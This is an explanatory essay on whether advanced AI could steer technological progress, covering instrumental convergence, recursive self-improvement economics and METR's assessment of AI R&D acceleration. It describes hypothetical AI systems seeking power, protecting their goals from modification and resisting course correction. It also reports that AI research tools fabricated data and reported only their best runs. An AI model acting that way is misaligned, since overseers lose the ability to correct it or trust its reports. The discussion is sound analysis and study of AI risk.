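# Could advanced AI steer the pace and direction of technological progress?

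## What the claim says and what it assumes

The pace of technological progress is how quickly people turn ideas into working tools, and its direction is which tools they end up with. People have so far determined both, mostly without planning to. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that advanced AI systems could come to determine them instead. In the mildest version of this claim, AI changes what people invent because so many researchers rely on it. In the most alarming version, AI systems pursue goals that no person shares, and they choose how fast technology develops, which technologies exist and eventually what happens to the physical world.

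### How people steer technology now

No single person or body steers technology today. Governments pay for most basic research. The usual reason, which Myers (2019) gives in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, is that firms can seldom capture the full value of a scientific discovery, so they have too little incentive to look for one. Hilgartner writes in *Whose Priority?* that the institutions that fund most research are those concerned with war, economic competition or disease. They do not share a plan. He lists international agencies, governments, companies, charities, universities, laboratories and individual researchers as setting priorities separately, often with different ideas of what is important. He adds that priorities usually shift only at the margins of existing work. Even one government's decisions may not form a strategy. Daniel Sarewitz pointed out in *Does Science Policy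 Matter?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the yearly American research budget is a total that analysts compile after congressional committees and agencies have made their decisions separately.

Companies develop what they expect to sell. Governments often subsidise that choice without trying to influence it. Richard Jones notes in Soft Machines' *An index of issues in UK science and innovation policy* that Britain's tax credit for research and development leaves the choice of research entirely to the businesses that claim it. Regulators mostly act later, when there is a product to ban or to hold back until its maker has tested it. Voters have little influence on any of this, since they are likely to care more about health, crime and the economy than about science funding, an argument Jones records in an earlier part of the same series.

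Researchers have more say over the direction of research than the budgets suggest. Most scientists at public and non-profit institutions choose their own problems with little oversight, and Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how hard it is to get them to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, runs competitions that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers and published closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. He then used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate the price of changing direction. A scientist would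 expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, much more than any common NIH grant provides. The estimate comes from a statistical model and covers only American biomedicine, so the exact sum deserves little weight. It is easier to believe the broader finding that redirecting researchers with money is slow and expensive, because they train for so long in one specialty.

If AI systems took over much of the research, they would probably take over this choice of problems first. A program would decide what to try next, or scientists would follow its suggestions. The friction that Myers measured might also shrink, because general-purpose software wouldn't have to retrain as a scientist does before working on something else. People, or anything else in a position to give the instructions, could then redirect science far more easily than people can now.

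### Weak and strong steering

AI steers technology in the weak sense when it changes the speed or direction of progress as a by-product of how people use it. It steers technology in the strong sense when it changes either to serve its own goals.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a clear case of weak steering in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a fictional scenario on his blog, Cold Takes. In the story, AI systems write papers on more efficient AI algorithms almost without help and do much of the design work at chip companies. They can also do most of the work of AI safety research, but that field stays small, with less money and attention, and progresses more slowly. As a result, technology advances faster towards more powerful AI than towards the means of keeping it safe. The companies' priorities create this imbalance and AI widens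 it, though at this stage of the story no AI system is trying to bring it about.

Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gives an example of strong steering. Suppose developers train a system to advance science and technology. During training, the system tends to score well whenever it gains control of more electric power, because extra power often comes with advancing technology or making money. It may then start to aim at electric power directly. Nobody notices for a long time, because both aims lead to much the same actions. If such a system later had influence over research projects, it would have a reason to prefer new generators to new vaccines, regardless of what its developers wanted.

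The two senses can look identical from outside. A surge in energy research might reflect what customers are paying for or an AI system's own goals, and a list of the new inventions would not show which. The difference should show up when people try to change course, because the AI has a stake in the outcome only in the strong case. In the weak case, people can move the money or rewrite the instructions.

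### Agents, goals and misalignment

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over many steps according to how well they serve some goal. A chess program is an agent that acts only on the board. If a company told a system to design a car that outsells all others and left it to work on its own, that system would be an agent acting in a much larger world.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with something else. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), gives the example of an AI system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. The system doesn't value money for its own sake, but it has an instrumental reason to want some because money would pay for research assistants and computers. Bales and colleagues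 stress that the arguments do not require AI to be conscious or to have humanlike beliefs and desires. It is enough that the system is good at tasks that bring power.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. The electricity-seeking system is misaligned even though its developers didn't ask for anything sinister or make a typo.

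*Superintelligence* means a system far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention. They assume this in order to study its policy consequences, and do not argue that it is likely. Superintelligence would make strong steering easier, but it may not be necessary. Copying software is cheap, and Bales and colleagues point out that a very large population of systems that are capable but not superintelligent might gain considerable power through numbers alone if they cooperated. People might also hand over power simply because the systems are useful.

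### The six premises

The full claim is that AI could take over the steering of technology for its own ends, and that this would go badly. It rests on six premises.

1. AI does enough research to change its pace.
2. AI's choices decide which technologies come into being.
3. AI has ends of its own.
4. Those ends give it reason to seek power and to shape technology.
5. Its influence reaches the physical world, and people cannot reverse it.
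6. The result harms people, through conflict or through indifference.

What counts as "enough" in premise 1 depends on whether research still has to wait for people at some step. If it does, speeding up everything else would achieve little. The premise does not require a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, though such a loop would strengthen it greatly. The "ends of its own" in premise 3 are goals that differ from what the makers and users want. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is meant to answer the objection that a clever enough machine would be benevolent. *Power* in premise 4 is the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. *Indifference* in premise 6 means giving human welfare no weight. An indifferent system might use up something people need without any hostility towards them, whereas conflict involves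 people and AI systems competing for resources or control.

Weak steering requires very little of this. Premise 1 is enough for AI to change the speed of progress, and premise 2 is enough for it to change the direction. Neither premise implies the other. AI could double every laboratory's output while people still chose all the topics, or it could do a small share of the work but choose everyone's topics.

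Only the strong sense needs premises 3 and 4. It also needs premise 1 or 2, since a system with its own goals couldn't steer technological progress if it neither did research nor chose projects. The argument needs premises 5 and 6 to get from strong steering to catastrophe. Someone could accept the first four and still expect people to notice what the system was doing and switch it off.

Weak steering can still be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that fast research could lead to a weapon capable of destroying humanity that is cheap and easy to build once invented. This danger exists even if no AI has aims of its own, provided that some people are willing to use the weapon and governments fail to stop them in time.

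Bales and colleagues divide the case for catastrophe differently, into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. The last question makes explicit an assumption behind the six premises, that people would let AI do all this. They answer that some people may not take the danger seriously, that competition gives companies and governments a reason to rush, and that a system could appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards.

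Because the full claim needs every premise, doubts about the separate premises multiply. Write *p*₁ for the probability of premise 1, *p*₂ for the probability of premise 2 given that premise 1 is true, and so on, each time assuming all the earlier ones. The probability of the whole is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

If each probability is 90%, *P* is about 53%. At 80% it is about 26%, and at 60% it is below 5%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that two people who disagree mildly at each step can reach very different totals. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises because the premises are related. If AI does nearly all research, it is more plausible that its choices decide what exists and that people would struggle to undo them, so treating the premises as independent would make the total too low. *P* doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe,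 since an AI system might seize power without first doing much research.

Published opinion varies about as much as the arithmetic suggests. Bales and colleagues report that a small group, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI, that Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and that David Thorstad doubts the risk is even that high. Bales and colleagues recommend reading the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, rather than proven or very probable, which seems right.

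### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought human survival depended on building the machine early.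 Good was arguing for premise 1 above, and his condition covers most of what people now debate under premises 3 to 6.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008, considers what happens if nobody secures that docility. His central point was that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His instrumental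 convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would share certain instrumental goals. He added one, "technological perfection", that bears directly on the steering of technology. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, so most agents have some reason to want it.

Bostrom hedged this claim more than many of his readers remember. Whether a technology counts as better depends on whose ends it serves, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Philosophers still dispute it. Dmitri Gallow argues in a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* that an agent with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to make choices that promote technological innovation.

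Karnofsky's 2021 essay combined Good's ideas about research with Omohundro's about goals. It described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones, and Karnofsky did not think it had to amount to general intelligence. Computers already contributed to innovation when he wrote, but the supply of human minds still limited it, and PASTA would remove that limit. He also thought that PASTA systems might acquire objectives their designers never intended, perhaps pursuing science at every opportunity, or seeking money and resources as a result of training on commercial tasks. His definition of PASTA is compatible with a modest acceleration of progress as well as with the explosive one he had in mind.

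## How AI could change the pace of research

### The feedback loop

The loop in Good's argument can start when AI systems do only part of the work of AI research, long before any machine surpasses people at everything. That work produces better AI systems, which then do more of the next round of research and do it faster. This loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the first half of the loop developed at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 the staff wrote code and documents themselves. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots into their files, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its codebase as they had between 2021 and 2024. Research did not speed up eightfold, because coding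 is only part of it. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit AI evaluator METR, applied several standard economic models, and in all of them a researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

The loop closes only if the extra research makes AI better. It does so largely by raising *algorithmic efficiency*, so that a model needs less computing power (or "compute") to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

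People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Two of that paper's nine authors found, in a note for METR (2026), that some writers mean any feedback from AI to its own development, while others mean only AI that improves itself with no human help. They prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. They define an *intelligence explosion* strictly, as growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, though many people use the phrase for any very rapid self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues reply to Good that machines able to design better machines might not set off an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

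### When progress accelerates

Economists model this with an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = c·A^φ·R^λ

*A* is the level of software, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the pace of improvement, and at lower values it helps less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they have used up the easy ideas. With constant effort, software would keep improving by the same percentage each year only if φ were 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, which is why steady progress has required more and more researchers.

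Now hold computing power fixed and suppose that AI does all the research, so that software twice as good provides twice the research effort. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^(φ+λ), where *k* is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of k·A^(φ+λ−1), which rises with *A* if φ + λ is greater than 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same condition as

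r = λ/(1−φ) > 1.

If λ = 1, then φ = 1 − 1/r, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before. The table gives the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 19% longer | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
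| 2.0 | 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after a little over nine years, so it must fail before then. Improvements would run out or hit physical limits, and r would fall below 1. The practical question is how much the software would improve before that happened.

### Estimates of r

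Nobody has observed r in the relevant case, where AI does all of the research, because that has never happened in any field. Economists infer it from the period when people did the research. If software has improved at a steady rate g_A while research effort grew at rate g_R, the equation implies that r = g_A/g_R.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. With other efficiency estimates they list, r would be about 0.8 if efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for the largest training runs, or about 2.1 if it has grown tenfold, an estimate that covers the whole process of building a model. The growth of research inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but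 nobody outside the company knows how large that share was at the start.

Much of the work on this question comes from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Because the range runs from well below the threshold to more than three times it, it doesn't settle whether r exceeds the threshold. They put the chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress at about 20%.

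Because AI does only part of the research today, an r above 1 isn't enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities and the effect of more capable AI on research effort. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. The economists used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which makes the feedback loop about 60% as strong as it would have to be. They call the calculation very rough, and they also think the 9% has been rising.

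### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work twelve times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 6.7, the other 20 days stay as they were, and the project takes 26.7 days. It runs 3.75 times faster, not twelve. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days untouched, so the project could never run more than five times faster. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the general formula is

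speed-up = 1/((1−f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI can do 80% of the work, research can go at most 5 times faster, and if it can do 95%, at most 20 times faster. The limit disappears only when AI can do everything. The last few percent of the work therefore affect the overall pace more than how fast AI does the rest.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that self-improving AI would progress faster and faster until it left human intelligence far behind. One of his objections is that any stage that doesn't speed up can become a bottleneck for all the others. He also argues that physical limits on computing will apply at some point, and that good ideas become harder to find. His best-known example of the latter comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density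 of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in computer chess.

The chip example is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Chip density doubled roughly every two years over that period, or about 35% a year, while the number of researchers grew by only about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but each increase in research effort still produced a much larger percentage increase in density. No explosion followed, because the chips were not doing the research. The growth model already includes rising difficulty in the value of φ, and this difficulty rules out acceleration only if r is below 1. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks,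 which the simple model leaves out, is stronger.

The most discussed bottleneck is compute for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models with them, and many ideas fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, with nearly all the rest going to experiments and other models it never released. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Tom Davidson responds in another Forethought piece, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), that better researchers would choose more informative experiments and run them at a smaller scale, and that more efficient algorithms would allow more experiments on the same chips.

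How much that helps depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write research effort as R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *L* is the labour of people and AI, *E* is compute for experiments, and both equal 1 today. A lower ρ makes it harder for one to replace the other. With ρ at −0.4 and compute unchanged, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by at most 5.7. With ρ at −0.2 the limit is 32, and at zero there is none. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how easily one can replace the other, which they describe as inconclusive, and the available data can't show whether a limit of 6 or 32 is more accurate.

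The loop could also run quickly for a while and then stall. This could happen if training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Once that process needs almost no computing power, the total has fallen by about half, and improving the process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and least where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

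*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, since many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. METR ran a small test of this, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and the models made only small further gains. People had also found it hard, needing about 16 hours of work for every 1% of extra speed, mostly spent on ideas that failed.

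### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has begun to matter comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They looked at training methods, computing power, AI use and test results, including results for three finished models more capable than any Anthropic had released.

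METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is a judgement based on all the evidence. Some press accounts confuse it with a statistical result METR also published, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

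The 1.9 figure depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. An acceleration on the index therefore doesn't prove an equal acceleration in everything AI can do.

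METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

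Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model reported working about 12 times faster on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. The two figures could still both be right, since by the bottleneck formula a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would double the overall pace.

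In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce the doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Discovering better algorithms takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She settles on roughly ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the employees' twelvefold estimate, but she assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the match is not independent evidence that it did.

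The assessment's weakest point is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's main reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, and promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Readers can be reasonably confident that progress at Anthropic sped up, but the 80% share credited to AI is a guess by well-informed people.

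Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. In September 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document released with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

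These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to stronger security and monitoring once AI makes its progress about twice as fast as before. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who read the later assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

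### Whether the speed-up will compound

Twice the pace is compatible with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's researchers, chips and spending have kept growing, and AI can double the effect of those inputs while progress at the new pace still depends on their growth. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean that progress kept speeding up with no new inputs, and a rising line on a chart is not enough to show that. Cunningham and colleagues also finished their paper in September, before METR published data from Anthropic's strongest models. If each new point on the index is now worth more than 9%, the loop is closer to the threshold than they calculated.

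Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that was likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, and it saw a substantial risk of further acceleration. It had little confidence in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine it.

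Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to how AI performs in real work. Many forecasts rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Benchmark tasks need answers that a computer can mark right or wrong, and Naam argues that this selects for tidier problems than people meet at work. He used data released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own offices. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His evidence doesn't cover Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, and he doesn't dispute that AI is very useful. But it does make rising benchmark scores weaker evidence that research will no longer need people.

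For METR's next round of tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential gains on some tasks but poor results where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Senior researchers spend much of their time on similar work, and if AI stays bad at it, that part of research will not get faster. However, these results may already be out of date, because public models trail the ones that METR saw inside Anthropic.

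### From AI research to other technology

Faster AI research would change the pace of technology as a whole only if the resulting AI were also good at things other than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could quickly become very good at making AI more efficient while having little effect on most industries. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Firms take time to adopt new tools, so these results probably understate what the newest systems can do.

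Mathematics and software are likely to benefit first, because researchers can check results without a laboratory. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* illustrates two years of progress in one with a mathematical problem that AI helped settle after 87 years. Other sciences require physical experiments, which take time. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, engineers have to build a reactor before they can test it, and doctors have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment is safe.

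Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory and desk work, then six years of clinical trials. If AI eliminated the first four years, the drug would arrive in six years instead of ten, which is only 1.7 times faster. But the pace of medicine also depends on how many drugs succeed, and most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that twice as many succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new medicines, even if each took just as long to develop. Better simulations could also replace some experiments, and companies could run more experiments at once.

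MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think gains like these could add up to a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They expect research effort by AI to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research and the slowness of experiments. Another Forethought paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), describes how the loop could extend beyond software. AI that improves only its own software is limited to existing chips. If it also designed better chips, and later ran the factories that make them, computing power would no longer be fixed and the bottleneck on experiments would ease. Income from AI already pays for more chips, so a slower version of this wider loop is running now. But new chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a loop that depends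 on them will be slower than one that only improves software.

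## How AI could change the direction of research

The direction of research is how people divide their effort among possible topics. Suppose a laboratory runs 60 projects on cancer and 40 on infections each year. If a tool leads it to move 20 projects from infections to cancer, the direction of its research changes, even though it still runs 100 projects a year. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is only about pace.

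Anthropic thinks AI could greatly speed up work while people still choose its direction. In one of three futures the company describes, The Decoder reports, people do this in firms where 100 employees produce the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They would have little time to direct it all. If 100 people oversaw the work of 10,000, they could spend just under five minutes of an eight-hour day on what one person used to do in a day. With the work of 100,000, they would have under 30 seconds. They would have to leave most of the small choices to software, and enough of those choices could together set the direction of the work.

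### Five channels of influence

AI could influence the direction of research by choosing problems, filtering results, allocating resources, writing the code that later work builds on, and designing the next AI systems. It could do all of this without goals of its own, so each is a possible route to weak steering.

Researchers already let AI suggest what to try next. Anthropic compared the next steps its models proposed during research sessions with the steps people chose. According to the summary site gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures give researchers a good reason to accept more suggestions. Choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing the topic of a research programme. But if thousands of researchers consult the same model, it may lead them all to the same hypotheses.

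Nobody can read every result, so whatever selects the results people see also influences what they work on next. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined two AI research tools, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. According to Library Learning Space, both tools made up data, and both ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in one run, it has a 64% chance of looking good at least once in twenty runs. Other researchers could then spend months following up a result that was due to chance.

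AI agents also decide how part of the research budget is spent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. Some agents start other agents, so their choices during a task determine part of this spending. Delegating research to AI need not leave less commercial fields with fewer resources. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for research that AI was driving, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. That is the reverse of the imbalance in Karnofsky's story, though one week of a company's own figures is weak evidence, and some safety research needs little computing power.

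Code can influence later work long after the project that produced it has ended. Other programs come to depend on a piece of code or a file format, and replacing it then means changing all of them. This is an example of what economists call *path dependence*, in which early choices, even arbitrary ones, limit what people can easily do later. Suppose two equally good code libraries, A and B, start with one user each, and every new project picks a library with a probability equal to its share of existing users. Library A's share eventually settles, but it is as likely to settle near 5% as near 50% or 95%, depending mostly on the earliest picks. Now suppose the same AI model writes the first ten projects and picks A for all of them. Library A then has 11 of the 12 users, and its expected long-run share is about 92%, even if every later project chooses by the original rule.

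AI now writes enough code for such habits to matter. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One model repeats the same habit everywhere, whereas the habits of many programmers vary and partly cancel out. The GitHub figure shows how far a habit could spread, but it isn't evidence that any harmful one has.

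AI can also help determine what the next generation of AI is good at. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, which largely shapes how a model behaves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page technical document on the models omits this contribution. If an AI system builds training exercises mainly from problems that a computer can mark, its successor will probably be better at those problems than at others. Researchers will then find the successor most useful for such questions and may choose to study more of them.

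### Directed technical change

Companies invent what they expect to sell, so a change in who is buying can redirect invention without anyone planning it. The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the standard model of this in *Directed Technical Change* (2002), in which inventors can improve the tools for either of two inputs to production, such as skilled and unskilled labour. Inventors are drawn to the more plentiful input because more users will buy the tools (the *market-size effect*), and to the scarcer input because its products sell for more (the *price effect*).

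The inputs could equally be human labour, *H*, and the labour of AI systems, *M*. Write *N*_H and *N*_M for the range of technologies that make each of them more productive. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, the long-run balance between them is

*N*_M/*N*_H = c·(*M*/*H*)^(σ−1),

where *c* is a constant and σ measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. If σ is 2, ten times as much AI labour per human worker shifts the balance tenfold towards technology for AI. At σ = 1 nothing changes. At σ = 0.5 the same increase shifts the balance about threefold towards technology for people, whose work has become the scarce and expensive part. These shifts are larger if past inventions of one kind make further inventions of that kind easier, which is another form of path dependence.

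So the model does not predict that all invention will tilt towards AI. AI companies buy chips, electricity, cooling equipment and data, and as they grow, inventors have more reason to improve those things. AI systems may also become customers themselves. An agent that picks software or a paid online service during a job is spending its user's money, so sellers have a reason to design products that agents will pick. Where AI cannot easily replace people, the price effect gives inventors more reason to improve tools that help people. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, which makes tools that help reviewers more valuable.

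There is good evidence that market size affects invention in general. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) that drug companies introduced more new drugs for the age groups whose share of the American market was growing. We can infer little from this about how strongly the growth of AI will redirect invention, because σ probably varies widely between kinds of work. Governments can also pay for research that has few customers, as they already do with most basic science.

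### The narrowing of scientific topics

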